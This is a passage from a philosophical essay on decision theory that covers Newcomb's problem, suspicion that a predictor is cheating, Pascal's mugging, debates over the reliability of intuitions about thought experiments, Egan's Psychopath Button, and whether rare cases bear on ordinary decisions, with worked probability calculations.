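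A longer record can even make things worse for the honest predictor. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show that unanimous evidence can lower our confidence in a hypothesis once we allow for a hidden fault in how the evidence arose. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that Omega is just guessing, gives 9% to an honest predictor with 99% accuracy, and gives 1% to a trick:

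| Correct predictions in a row | Guessing | Honest predictor | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 88% | 11% |
| 100 | 0% | 77% | 23% |
| 500 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

Omega's first ten correct predictions rule out guessing, and mostly make honest prediction more likely. After that, an unbroken record is evidence against honest prediction, because an honest predictor would be expected to make some mistakes. One wrong prediction in the first 100 would rule out a trick that never fails, although a careful cheat would occasionally get one wrong on purpose.

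The physicist E. T. Jaynes made a similar argument about telepathy in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. He had not seen the experiment and could be sure only that someone had reported it in a verifiable reference. If a reader starts out thinking deception is more likely than telepathy, more sensational results will strengthen his belief in deception.

### If the boxes are rigged

A trick of this kind changes what CDT recommends, because the agent's choice now *causes* the opaque box to be full or empty. Let t be her probability that the boxes are rigged, and p her probability that the million is there if they are not:

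One box: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: t × $1,000 + (1 − t) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The terms containing p are the same in both lines, so taking one box is better when

t × $1,000,000 > $1,000, so t > 0.001

A suspicion of more than one in 1,000 is enough, and the agent in the table passes that threshold before Omega has made any predictions. The threshold depends on the prizes. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) reduced the million to $10,000 because he wasn't sure becoming a millionaire would do the player any good. With his prize, t would have to be above 10%.

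The philosopher McKay raised this kind of suspicion in her 2004 paper *Newcomb's problem: The causalists get rich*. In passages that Slezak quotes, she says that the predictor's extraordinary reliability undermines your belief that your choice has no influence, and that you might suspect "some very cleverly arranged cheating".

Slezak objects that McKay has no right to remove the puzzle by changing the story, and he makes the same objection to other ordinary explanations of the predictor's success. He agrees that we would be desperate for such an explanation if we met a real predictor, just as we would if we came across a real Escher staircase.

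McKay is right about what a real person should suspect, and Slezak is right that a critic who adds a trapdoor has changed the problem. A designer can satisfy both by giving the agent better evidence. For instance, the agent might have sealed the opaque box herself before choosing and held it ever since. She would then have good reason to believe that nobody has touched the contents.

Even an agent who has ruled out cheating might conclude that her choice affects the past. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, discuss a 1954 example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for months, investigates, and finds no ordinary explanation. Dummett thinks it would then be rational to keep saying it. Price and Liu turn this into a Newcomb problem by charging the man tuppence for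 each "Click!". If he can regard the word as preventing the bill, paying is also rational according to CDT. If supporters of CDT insist that a cause can't come after its effect, they have to explain why this rule should determine what it is rational to do.

Newcomb's problem gives the agent less reason to believe in backward causation than Dummett's envelopes do, because she has been told that Omega studied her beforehand, which is an ordinary explanation of its success.

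*Against Newcomb*, a blog post by thiagovscoelho (2025), argues that it is always irrational to believe you are in Newcomb's problem. The case for taking one box requires the agent to know that her act will probably match the prediction, without relying on evidence about which act she will choose, which the philosopher Terence Horgan calls act-independent knowledge. The post argues that she could have this knowledge only by knowing of some mechanism that links the prediction to her act. If the mechanism settles what she does regardless of her deliberation, she has no decision to make, but if her deliberation makes a difference, she can no longer know that her act will match the prediction.

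The last step doesn't follow, because a predictor can foresee the deliberation too. A waiter who has served the same customer for years may know that she will read the whole menu and then order the fish. She does deliberate, but if she knew how often he had been right, she could reasonably expect him to be right again.

### Pascal's mugging

A large enough prize can outweigh an agent's disbelief. Suppose she thinks Omega's game is almost certainly a hoax in which the opaque box is always empty. EDT still recommends giving up the certain $1,000 if she thinks there is just over a one in 1,000 chance that Omega is a genuine predictor with 99% accuracy. If a promoter could raise the prize without limit, an even smaller chance would be enough.

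Yudkowsky (2007) introduced a swindle of this kind in *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) made it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal says he finds this promise much harder to believe, because he doubts that the mugger has so much.

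The mugger now says that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can produce any finite amount of happiness by magic. He asks how likely it is that he will deliver on any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10^16. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he values happy days in proportion to their number. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

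10^18 / 10^16 − 1 = 99 happy days

and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal seems to go wrong by giving the same probability to every possible promise, though he had just doubted one because of its size. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a sequel by Hiller and Hasan (2023), Pascal refuses to state odds until he has heard the offer. He compares the trick to a contest to name the higher number, which whoever goes second can always win.

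Hearing the offer first doesn't help if Pascal's credence falls too slowly as promises grow and the mugger knows how slowly. Suppose his credence in a promise of x happy days is k / x^a, where k is his credence in a promise of one day and a measures how fast it falls. He will pay if

x × k / x^a > 1

For any a below 1, the mugger can solve this for x:

x > (1 / k)^(1 / (1 − a))

With k at one in 10 quadrillion, he has to promise the following:

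| How fast credence falls | Happy days needed |
|---|---|
| Not at all (a = 0) | More than 10^16 |
| With the square root of the promise (a = 0.5) | More than 10^32 |
| Almost in proportion to the promise (a = 0.9) | More than 10^160 |
| In proportion or faster (a = 1 or more) | No promise is enough |

The number 10^160 is vast, but it costs the mugger nothing to say it.

One solution is therefore a credence that shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries

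1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

which keeps the expected reward below a millionth of a day for every x. But he needs a reason to believe this formula apart from its convenience. Yudkowsky considers a standard way of assigning probabilities, in which each extra binary digit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In one notation, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion threes, and Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people, which is far more and takes only one extra symbol to write. On this method, the probability can't shrink nearly as fast as the threat grows.

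The economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for the credence to fall. The more people a stranger claims to have in his power, the less likely his claim is to reflect what will happen to them. Yudkowsky later objected that this kind of penalty could make us reject even overwhelming evidence that we can affect vast numbers of people.

Hiller and Hasan's mugger gets around the formula another way, by introducing a boss who will have 2^x colleagues silently make the same promise of x days. This makes the expected reward unlimited again. Pascal answers with a formula in which the probability falls even faster, and the mugger accuses him of choosing probabilities to get the result he wants. The accusation has some force, because Pascal's ordinary reasons to trust a larger promise less don't show that his trust should fall this fast for every number the mugger could name.

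Another reply is to put a limit on utility. If no amount of happiness could be worth more to Pascal than 10^10 happy days are now, a one in 10^16 chance of the best possible reward is worth only a millionth of a happy day. This works whatever the mugger promises, but only because Pascal's credence is so low. If he gave the mugger a one in a million chance of telling the truth, a large enough promise could still be worth almost 10,000 happy days to him. A limit may also misdescribe what someone wants. Yudkowsky says he loves life without limit and shouldn't have to change his values to protect a theory.

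Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. Some unseen being might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet. If that is as likely as the mugger's story, the two possibilities cancel out. But they have to cancel almost exactly. With 10^18 happy days at stake, paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting them by more than 1 in 10^18. Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about which possibility is more likely. One pointed out that people keep their word more often than chance, and another that a mugger has an obvious reason to lie.

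A blog post, *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), uses the same symmetry to argue against training yourself to take one box. It puts the odds against ever meeting Newcomb's predictor at a million to one or more, and considers a being that rewards greed just as likely. This argument is more convincing than the reply to the mugger, because nobody has yet made a claim that could make one being more likely than the other.

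A mugger can make his case without claiming magic powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and relies on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect the long-term future of humanity. Pascal can't dismiss the argument by doubting the mugger's honesty, because it would be just as good if Pascal had thought of it himself.

### Powerful and dishonest characters

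Bostrom's Pascal asks whether the mugger is lying. Agents in other cases rarely need to ask, because the designer makes the powerful character honest. A contributor to the forum exchange about adversaries complained that a powerful being who cheats makes a dull problem in decision theory, but that people are far more likely to meet a cheat than an honest one.

When a being demonstrates its power, it gives the agent more tricks to worry about without showing that it is honest. A being that can simulate the agent's brain can probably also empty a sealed box or hire actors to play the earlier winners.

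The possibility of fraud can reverse a theory's advice. In XOR Blackmail, EDT recommends paying the $1,000 that an honest predictor's letter demands, because payment is a sign that the house has no termites. Suppose instead that the homeowner thinks a swindler who sends this letter to everybody is 20 times as likely to have picked her as a real predictor is to be considering her. As before, 1% of houses have termites. Once she has the letter, her probabilities are

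P(termites | she pays) = (20 × 0.01) / (20 + 0.99) = 0.95%

P(termites | she refuses) = (20 × 0.01 + 0.01) / (20 + 0.01) = 1.05%

Multiplying the exact difference by the $1 million that termites would cost her gives about $966. This is less than the $1,000 demand, so EDT now recommends throwing the letter away.

Supporters of CDT can answer that EDT still gives bad advice when the letter is genuine, and they are right that a general theory has to cover that case too. But the example also shows that followers of EDT would be much harder to blackmail than the story suggests if they were as suspicious of strangers as most people are.

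### Checking a claimed predictor

With enough time and access, an agent could test much of what a designer stipulates. She should first prevent tampering, for example by having the predictor give each forecast to someone she trusts before the participant chooses, and by keeping the boxes under guard. She should also count every trial, since a promoter can make guessing look like prediction by reporting only the successes. The statistician Persi Diaconis, whose work on supposed psychic powers is the subject of *Statistics and ESP research (Diaconis)* (2012), recommended that researchers regularly use magicians and psychologists as observers.

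Random choices can show whether a predictor is predicting or cheating. As *Cheating Omega* points out, even a very good predictor can't foresee the result of a truly random device, although it might predict the numbers an ordinary computer program generates. Suppose 20 participants let a truly random device choose for them. An honest predictor would match about half of their choices, and would match all 20 only about once in a million tries. If the boxes are rigged, the contents will match every time. The experimenter should keep secret which participants are using the device, because a cheat could otherwise switch off the mechanism for them.

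A randomised trial could also reveal what the predictor relies on, which matters for FDT. Before the predictor examines anyone, the experimenter could teach a randomly chosen half of the participants the case for taking one box. If the lesson changes their choices and the forecasts change too, the predictor is detecting something about how people decide. If the forecasts stay the same and become less accurate, the predictor was probably relying on something the lesson couldn't alter, such as a gene or a nationality.

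Pascal has no comparable test, since he can't observe 10^18 happy days before he pays for them. He could ask for a small miracle first, and a refusal would count against the mugger. But even a real miracle would prove only that the mugger had some power, and Pascal would still have to decide how far to trust a man who had just tried to rob him.

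## Can we trust our judgements about unrealistic cases?

Even if Newcomb's predictor existed and the agent had every reason to trust its record, readers would still have to judge what she should do. Anyone who offers the case as a counterexample relies on that judgement. Machery (2017), in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, argues that such judgements are usually unreliable, and that philosophers should therefore suspend judgement about a case unless they know it is an exception.

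### Why strange cases may mislead us

Machery thinks people are good at telling knowledge from ignorance and right from wrong in everyday life, and that they judge most imaginary situations well too. But philosophical cases tend to have features that make these judgements less reliable. Many describe situations that readers have had no practice in judging. Irrelevant details of the story can sway readers. And many cases separate properties that usually occur together.

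In ordinary life, an act that is evidence of a good outcome, such as studying for an exam, nearly always helps to cause that outcome. Someone could spend her whole life judging acts by what they are evidence of, or by what they cause, and never notice which she was doing. In Newcomb's problem, the two ways of judging give different answers, and she can't tell from experience which to trust.

A designer who wants to test EDT against CDT has to separate what an act is evidence for from what it causes in this way. Dixon (2024) reports in *X-Phi within its proper bounds* that Machery compares this practice to laboratory science. Natural phenomena rarely discriminate between theories, so scientists create artificial conditions in which the theories make different predictions.

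A physicist can test a detector on a source of known strength before using it on an unknown one. A thought experiment relies on the reader's judgement instead of a detector, and we can't first test that judgement on Newcomb problems with agreed answers, because there are none.

Incidental details can also affect our judgements about decision problems. Bomb and the ransomware story have much the same structure, but we find it far easier to approve of a company that refuses to pay a criminal than of a man who chooses to burn to death.

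### What the surveys found

Machery's evidence comes from about two decades of experiments in which researchers asked members of the public to judge philosophers' cases. They tested whether judgements differed between groups, such as men and women or people from different countries, and whether they changed with the wording or order of the cases. Machery concludes that very few cases are free of both kinds of effect. The effects are rarely very large, but they can add up.

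One of these cases is Nozick's experience machine, which offers someone a permanent life of pleasure in a virtual world that she will believe is real. Most people refuse, and many philosophers infer that a good life requires more than pleasure. But in a 2010 study that Dixon describes, people who imagined they were already in the machine were unwilling to leave it. People may prefer to keep whatever life they have. Another study found that men were about twice as likely as women to enter the machine.

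People agree much more about a kind of case that Edmund Gettier used in 1963 against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In a recent version called Hospital, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, hasn't come home, so he rings a hospital and hears that a Mary Jones is a patient there. That patient is a different woman, but his wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack. Paul has good reason to believe that his wife is in hospital, and she is, but he doesn't seem to know that she is. In one study, 86% of American respondents agreed that he doesn't know, as did 95% of Brazilians, 88% of Indians and 91% of Japanese.

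Hawke and Schoonen (2020) use these results in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* to defend some thought experiments against Machery. They admit that the figures vary between Gettier cases. In another study, 85% said that Paul lacked knowledge, but only 63% said the same about someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Machery counts judgements as unreliable if the answers, averaged over the different versions, are close to an even split. Here the average is 74%, which they regard as substantial agreement. They also point out that the two cases may differ in ways that matter to knowledge, so people could be right to treat them differently.

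Newcomb's problem does worse on this measure. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, 65% of people took one box, so if only one choice is rational, at least 35% got it wrong. The stakes were tiny, though, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what people would think on reflection.

Hawke and Schoonen divide Hospital into two parts to explain why it is easy to judge. First, Paul receives information about the wrong woman, which clearly teaches him nothing about his wife, wherever she is. Second, his wife is in another hospital, which makes his belief true. Both parts are mundane, and a careful reader can judge them separately and combine the answers.

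If we try the same thing with Newcomb's problem, we get conflicting answers. Someone who knew only that the contents of the boxes were already settled would take both, while someone who knew only that one-boxers usually leave much richer would presumably take one. Each of these judgements is easy to make, but they don't tell us what to do when both facts are true.

So the defence of Hospital doesn't extend to every case, and Hawke and Schoonen don't claim it does. They tentatively accept a narrower version of Machery's argument, which says that we should suspend judgement about exotic cases. They also distinguish doubt about whether a case is possible from doubt about whether we can judge correctly what would be true in it. Neal's description of a feasible predictor answers the first doubt about Newcomb's problem, but not the second.

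### Orange elephants

Cappelen, in *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, denies that the unusualness of a case makes our judgements about it unreliable. Nobody has seen an orange elephant, but we can easily judge whether an imaginary one is running. Machery replies that the elephant's colour isn't "germane" to that judgement, just as the fantasy setting of *Game of Thrones* doesn't affect whether a character is lying.

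Cappelen complains that Machery never explains what "germane" means, and offers a case in which colour clearly is germane. A room contains two pink elephants, one orange elephant and one grey one. If seven more orange elephants walk in and none leave, there are obviously eight orange elephants in the room.

Cappelen is right that strangeness alone does little to make our judgements about a case unreliable. But we count orange elephants by a rule we have tested on everything else we count. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about which rule to apply, and their experience with everyday decisions about umbrellas and exams fits both rules. The more serious worry for decision theory is therefore that its cases separate properties that usually go together. Cappelen thinks his reply to the worry about strangeness also answers this one, but he leaves the argument to the reader.

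Cappelen also objects that Machery hasn't shown that philosophers *must* use disturbing cases, which would take a detailed study of many arguments. This is a reasonable demand for philosophy as a whole, but for EDT and CDT we can tell from the formulas whether philosophers must use such cases.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri (2023), in *Challenges for an experimentalist's skepticism about cases*, argue that Machery's position defeats itself. Machery holds that philosophers can't establish "modally immodest" claims, which are ambitious claims about what must be true in any possible situation. They reply that his criticism of thought experiments is itself such a claim. Dixon makes a related objection to two of Machery's premises, that unreliable judgements are seriously deficient and that we should suspend judgement when most judgements of a kind have this defect. Philosophers usually support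 principles like these with thought experiments.

*In Defense of Modest Modal Skepticism* (Machery, 2023) answers that the book uses thought experiments but doesn't depend on them. The book was directed against unrestricted claims about possibility and necessity, not against claims about, for example, what the laws of nature allow.

In decision theory, the claim that CDT identifies the rational choice in every possible decision problem is unrestricted. A more modest defender could say that CDT gives good advice in any situation that the laws of nature permit. She could then ignore cases involving a demon with supernatural foresight, but would still have to address those involving a seller who predicts customers' choices with 55% accuracy.

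Even if Machery's argument defeated itself, that wouldn't make our judgements about Newcomb's problem reliable. People would still disagree about the case, and we would still need to explain why.

### Quick rules and false counterexamples

Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, a draft chapter of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, traces some mistaken judgements to heuristics, which are quick rules such as sniffing food to check whether it has gone off. We use many heuristics without noticing, and treat their results as facts that any theory has to fit. Some of these results are false, so a true theory can seem to have counterexamples.

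Williamson describes the heuristic that small changes don't matter. Suppose you read that Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him. If someone asks where she was when she slapped him, you will say London. This doesn't follow from the story, since her step could have taken her out of London, but a single step seems too small to make a difference. The heuristic saves us from rechecking everything whenever something changes.

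The same heuristic can produce a contradiction in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think it is rational to take one box if the predictor is right 99% of the time. A fall to 98.9% seems too small to matter, and so does a further fall to 98.8%. After 490 such steps, the predictor is right half the time, and you are still giving up $1,000 because of a forecast no better than a coin toss. Under EDT, the right answer changes from one box to two when accuracy falls below 50.05%, although that figure wouldn't strike a reader as important.

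If a heuristic gives inconsistent results, no theory can agree with all of them. Williamson doesn't take this as a reason to give up on judgement, just as visual illusions aren't a reason to give up on sight. If we can work out which heuristic produced a judgement and where that heuristic tends to fail, we can decide how much to trust the judgement.

False counterexamples are especially harmful when theorists adjust a theory to suit each one. Statisticians call this kind of mistake overfitting. If ten measurements lie close to a straight line, a curve with enough bends can pass exactly through all of them. But the curve follows the measurement errors as well as the trend, so it will probably predict an eleventh measurement less accurately than the line would. A philosopher who adds a clause to a theory for each new counterexample runs the same risk.

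### From one theory to the next

*Splitting Decision Theories*, an online post, describes a cycle in research on how an AI should make decisions. Someone proposes a decision theory. Someone else invents a case where an agent who follows it does badly, for instance by losing all its money to a blackmailer. Then someone proposes another theory that handles that case. The post's author feels as if a new theory appears every year or so. There will always be more cases to find, because any two distinct theories give different answers to some problem.

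The post proposes to define, for any two theories, the complete set of problems on which they differ, and to compare how well agents do across that set. A reader replied that it is hard to say what counts as doing badly. Supporters of CDT don't accept that two-boxers fail in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who counts two-boxing as a failure has almost assumed a rival theory already. General principles don't obviously help. The reader is attracted to two of them, that outcomes known to be impossible should be irrelevant and that an agent shouldn't want to change her own decision theory, but thinks they contradict each other.

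Much of the history of decision theory fits the cycle. Cases like the smoking lesion led philosophers to move from EDT to CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares then proposed FDT, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and still recommends smoking in the lesion case. MacAskill and Schwarz responded with the cases Bomb and Procreation.

A theory can be inspired by a counterexample without being overfitted. We can test for overfitting by checking how the theory handles cases its author didn't have in mind. For instance, the amendment to CDT that blocks the 20-cent Dutch book makes the choice in Newcomb's problem depend on an earlier decision about a peppermint, which is a typical sign of overfitting. EDT and standard CDT are less open to this charge because each is a single short formula with no clauses for special cases.

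### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's case against CDT is part of the same cycle. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) recalls that EDT's failures in cases like the smoking lesion converted him to CDT. He then describes cases he considers fatal to CDT, and says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

In Egan's best-known case, Paul is deciding whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much rather live in a world without psychopaths, but he would far rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press it, and reports that almost everyone agrees.

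To see what CDT recommends, let leaving the button alone be worth 0 to Paul, pressing it and surviving 10, and pressing it and dying −90. Suppose that 95% of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 1% of those who wouldn't, and that Paul starts out 2% confident that he will press. His probability of being a psychopath is then

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.9%

Pressing the button can't turn Paul into a psychopath. CDT therefore uses the 2.9%, while EDT uses the probability given that he presses:

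CDT's value of pressing = 0.971 × 10 − 0.029 × 90 = 7.1

EDT's value of pressing = 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85

CDT recommends pressing and EDT recommends leaving the button alone.

Egan has a second case with the same structure, the Murder Lesion. Mary is thinking of shooting Alfred. She has practised and expects she would hit him, but she also knows that most people who try to commit murder have a brain lesion that ruins their aim at the last moment. Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. CDT recommends shooting. Egan finds this irrational too, but says some people have no clear intuition about the case.

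If the two cases have the same structure, one possible reason people react to them differently is the size of the loss, since Paul may die. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon argues that considering risk aversion might make the Psychopath Button less troubling for supporters of CDT. Readers who dislike gambling with death may be objecting to maximising expected utility, which EDT also requires, rather than to how CDT calculates it.

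### Has Paul finished deliberating?

James Joyce's reply is that Egan applies CDT before Paul has used all the information available to him. The figure of 2.9% depends on Paul's being nearly certain that he won't press. If he starts to lean towards pressing, he learns something about himself and should revise it:

| Paul's confidence that he will press | Probability that he is a psychopath | CDT's value of pressing |
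|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 7.1 |
| 5% | 5.7% | 4.3 |
| 9.6% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 48% | −38 |

Paul should keep revising his confidence that he will press the button until it reaches 9.6%, when the two options look equally good. The man in Damascus reached a balance between his two cities in the same way. Schwarz points out that Paul can't settle on leaving the button alone either, because he would then be confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing would look better. CDT therefore implies that Paul should be undecided.

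On this account, CDT doesn't require Paul to press, but pressing still counts as no worse than leaving the button alone. If 1,000 people deliberate as Paul does and 96 of them press, about 91 of those 96 will die. Someone who thinks pressing is plainly irrational will still object.

Another defence of CDT is that its critics have a different situation in mind. CDT recommends pressing to a man who is confident that he won't press, and therefore that he is sane. Readers who condemn pressing imagine a man who does press, and who is almost certainly a psychopath. These descriptions are inconsistent, so the readers' verdict needn't contradict CDT's recommendation.

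The difficulty with this defence is that Paul knows from the beginning that 95% of people who press are psychopaths. He can foresee how pressing would look once he had decided on it, and Egan objects that CDT doesn't let Paul act on this knowledge. Even on this defence, CDT can recommend a choice that looks wrong as soon as the agent decides to make it, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to guide decisions.

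Other defenders of CDT's advice reject the intuition. Ahmed, in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also relies on what supporters of CDT already accept about Newcomb problems. If these arguments work, nobody can consistently take both boxes and condemn Paul for pressing, so Egan's case can't persuade a firmly committed two-boxer.

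In *Push the Button*, Ahmed argues that if we trusted the intuition about Paul, we would have to give up transitivity in another case. Transitivity is the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and Ahmed thinks we should not abandon it to keep the intuition. This argument relies less on any one verdict, since it compares the intuition about Paul with a principle that covers every kind of choice.

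### Verdicts as clues to reasons

*How to not do decision theory backwards* argues that philosophers should not start from a verdict such as "I should take this option" and then choose a decision theory that agrees with it. It compares philosophers who do this to a clever friend who goes to a casino to play a new dice game. Asked why, he says that playing just seemed right, so he assigned higher probabilities to the outcomes where he would win. He should have worked out the probabilities before deciding whether to play.

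A verdict that you should choose an option is a judgement that you have decisive reasons to choose it. The verdict can't be one of those reasons, so any justification has to come from the reasons themselves. A strong verdict is useful because it prompts us to look for them. Once we have found some, we should ask how convincing they are independently of the verdict.

The smoking lesion, for example, suggests that we shouldn't try to "manage the news" by choosing acts that are merely signs of good outcomes. But many people also think that they should cooperate with an exact copy of themselves in a prisoners' dilemma, apparently because the copy is bound to do the same. That reasoning looks very much like managing the news. FDT avoids the conflict by treating the agent as the procedure that she and her copy both run. The essay questions whether that is a believable account of what a person is,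 and objects to accepting it only because it produces the desired verdict.

Egan's case is useful in this way even to people who aren't sure what Paul should do. CDT's supporters often sum up their theory as doing what you expect to bring about the best results. Egan points out that the formula is slightly different, because it holds fixed the agent's present beliefs about what causes what. Paul can expect to die if he presses the button and still find that the formula ranks pressing above not pressing. A supporter of CDT has to decide whether the summary or the formula better expresses the reason for accepting the theory.

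The "backwards" essay grants that a strong verdict might be a sign of good reasons we haven't yet put into words, but sees little evidence for this. We quickly find the obvious reasons behind our verdicts, so we know something about how reliably verdicts point to those. We have far less experience with reasons that take years to discover. According to the essay, verdicts we can't yet explain would deserve more weight if philosophers kept records of how often they led to good reasons.

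The essay treats intuitions about reasons as more trustworthy. It says that someone who finds it arbitrary to assign unequal probabilities to the six sides of a die isn't making a prediction, so it makes no sense to ask how reliable she is. This is hard to accept. A principle can seem compelling because we have only ordinary cases in mind, and Williamson's heuristics could affect our opinion of a principle as easily as our opinion of a case. One of the essay's own examples of a compelling reason is that you should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences, which supporters of FDT reject in Bomb.

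Looking for reasons therefore makes the disagreement easier to examine, though it doesn't end it. A reason for a verdict about Paul, unlike the verdict itself, applies to many decisions, including ordinary ones, where we can check whether we accept what it implies.

### What a loss can prove

A designer can also try to avoid relying on verdicts by showing that followers of a theory lose money. In Adversarial Offer, someone who follows CDT loses an average of 25 cents. Supporters of CDT can check the arithmetic without imagining being the buyer or consulting any feeling about what he should do.

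To conclude that the buyer is irrational, we need a premise as well as the arithmetic. One candidate is that if an agent has accurate beliefs about the rules and cares only about money, it is irrational for him to choose an option that loses money on average when he could walk away and lose nothing. Most people would probably accept this premise, but it is still an intuition. Defenders of CDT can reject it by arguing that the buyer chose the option with the best expected effects, given his beliefs about the boxes.

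The premise draws some of its appeal from ordinary gambling. We rightly think that someone who keeps losing at roulette should stop. But roulette bets both lose money on average and have a negative expected value by CDT's calculation. In Adversarial Offer, the buyer loses money on average by making purchases that have a positive expected value by CDT's calculation. The designer has again separated two properties that normally go together, as Machery would expect.

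The 20-cent Dutch book also depends on the assumption that a bad pattern of choices reveals something wrong with at least one of them. It needs this assumption because the buyer's certain loss comes from choices on different days. The "backwards" essay questions arguments of this kind because they don't identify what is wrong with the preference behind any single choice.

Even so, the premise about avoidable losses has an advantage over a verdict about Paul or Newcomb's boxes. Its supporters can state it before they see any cases. It also applies to every decision theory, so they have to accept it even when it counts against one they like. Wells's coin-and-light case raises a similar problem for followers of EDT, who pay $2,000 that followers of CDT keep.

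## Which lessons carry over to ordinary decisions?

A follower of CDT loses 25 cents on average in Adversarial Offer, but most people will never meet a seller who fills boxes according to a forecast, or a predictor with a million dollars to give away. They may wonder why it matters which theory gives better advice in these cases.

### What a rare mistake costs

Suppose a woman is convinced that one-boxing is right in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she thinks two-boxing would cost her $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000. She also thinks there is a one in a billion chance that she will ever face the problem. By her own reckoning, the expected cost of following CDT is

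$799,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = $0.0008

which is less than a tenth of a cent for her whole life. If learning another theory would take an evening that she values at $50, it would be worth her while only if her chance of meeting the predictor were above about one in 16,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the deflationary argument, and refer to discussions of it by the philosopher David Gauthier in 1989 and by Ahmed in 2014. A follower of EDT can say much the same about XOR Blackmail, since few homeowners get letters from honest and accurate predictors. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book of that name, agrees that in most decisions the option with good effects is also the one that brings good news.

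The one-in-a-billion chance depends on what we count as a Newcomb problem. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, calls the problem "closed" if the agent doesn't know the prediction when she chooses and "open" if she does. Closed problems may be very rare, but Greene thinks open ones are everywhere. A university grants tenure according to how it expects a lecturer to behave afterwards, and a parole board releases prisoners on the same basis. With Newcomb's prizes, such forecasts need to be only a little better than chance to create a Newcomb problem, or right about two-thirds of the time if we assume that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

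In another of Greene's examples, one person is both predictor and agent. A runner who can't face her usual four laps of the park promises herself that she may stop after three. The promise gets her out of the door only if she expects to keep it. After three laps, however, a fourth will seem the best thing to do, and if she foresees this she stays at home. Suppose that she values every lap equally and forecasts her own behaviour correctly with probability R. If she would stop at three, she runs an average of 3R laps. If she would carry on, she runs an average of 4 × (1 − R). Being disposed to stop is better when

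3R > 4 × (1 − R), so R > 4/7

or about 57%. Greene thinks that people who are bad at deceiving themselves know themselves at least that well.

These examples suggest that prediction is common in ordinary life, but they don't show that CDT in particular often goes wrong. By the end of her third lap, the runner knows what she predicted, so running a fourth would give her no bad news about that prediction, and she should run it according to both EDT and CDT. If this is a failure, both theories share it, so it gives her no reason to switch from one to the other.

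Many ordinary predictors also rely on people's past behavior, which gives them a causal reason to behave well. In *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, jaek (2019) imagines someone who keeps meeting Newcomb predictors on the street, and thinks she should take one box if they judge her by her past choices. If Newcomb problems became common and predictors relied on people's records, CDT would often recommend this too, just as it can recommend cooperating in other repeated games. Suppose that taking one box today makes tomorrow's predictor 0.2 percentage points more likely to fill the opaque box. She then gives up $1,000 today for an expected gain of 0.002 × $1,000,000 = $2,000 tomorrow.

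How often people face Newcomb's problem also depends on what they believe. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book, notes that an agent faces the problem as long as she believes that someone has predicted her choice. It suggests that Calvinists who believe in predestination may effectively be in this position, since a virtuous life could be a sign of salvation without causing it. The post also describes how an experimenter could produce the belief. He gives you a pill and says that it blocks new memories for a few minutes, that you faced the same two boxes yesterday, and that he has filled today's opaque box according to what you did then. You have watched him make correct predictions about other people, who may be paid actors. The post's guess is that many people would be more than 80% confident that he was telling the truth.

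### What a rare case can teach

The deflationary argument is about whether to use a theory and leaves open whether it is true. Anyone who offers EDT or CDT as an account of what rationality is is making a claim about rare decisions as well as common ones. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* therefore holds that it doesn't matter how easily a case could arise, as long as we clearly understand what it would involve.

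The post's own example is a more detailed smoking lesion. You believe that a gene causes cancer and also causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. Other people have a weak desire at most. You don't have the gene, but you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. Since every carrier smokes, not smoking would be excellent news, so EDT recommends not smoking, while CDT recommends smoking. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here because it relies on your knowing your own desires. The post expresses some doubt about whether the story is coherent. If it is, and EDT's advice is clearly bad, then EDT has a problem even if nobody ever has such a gene.

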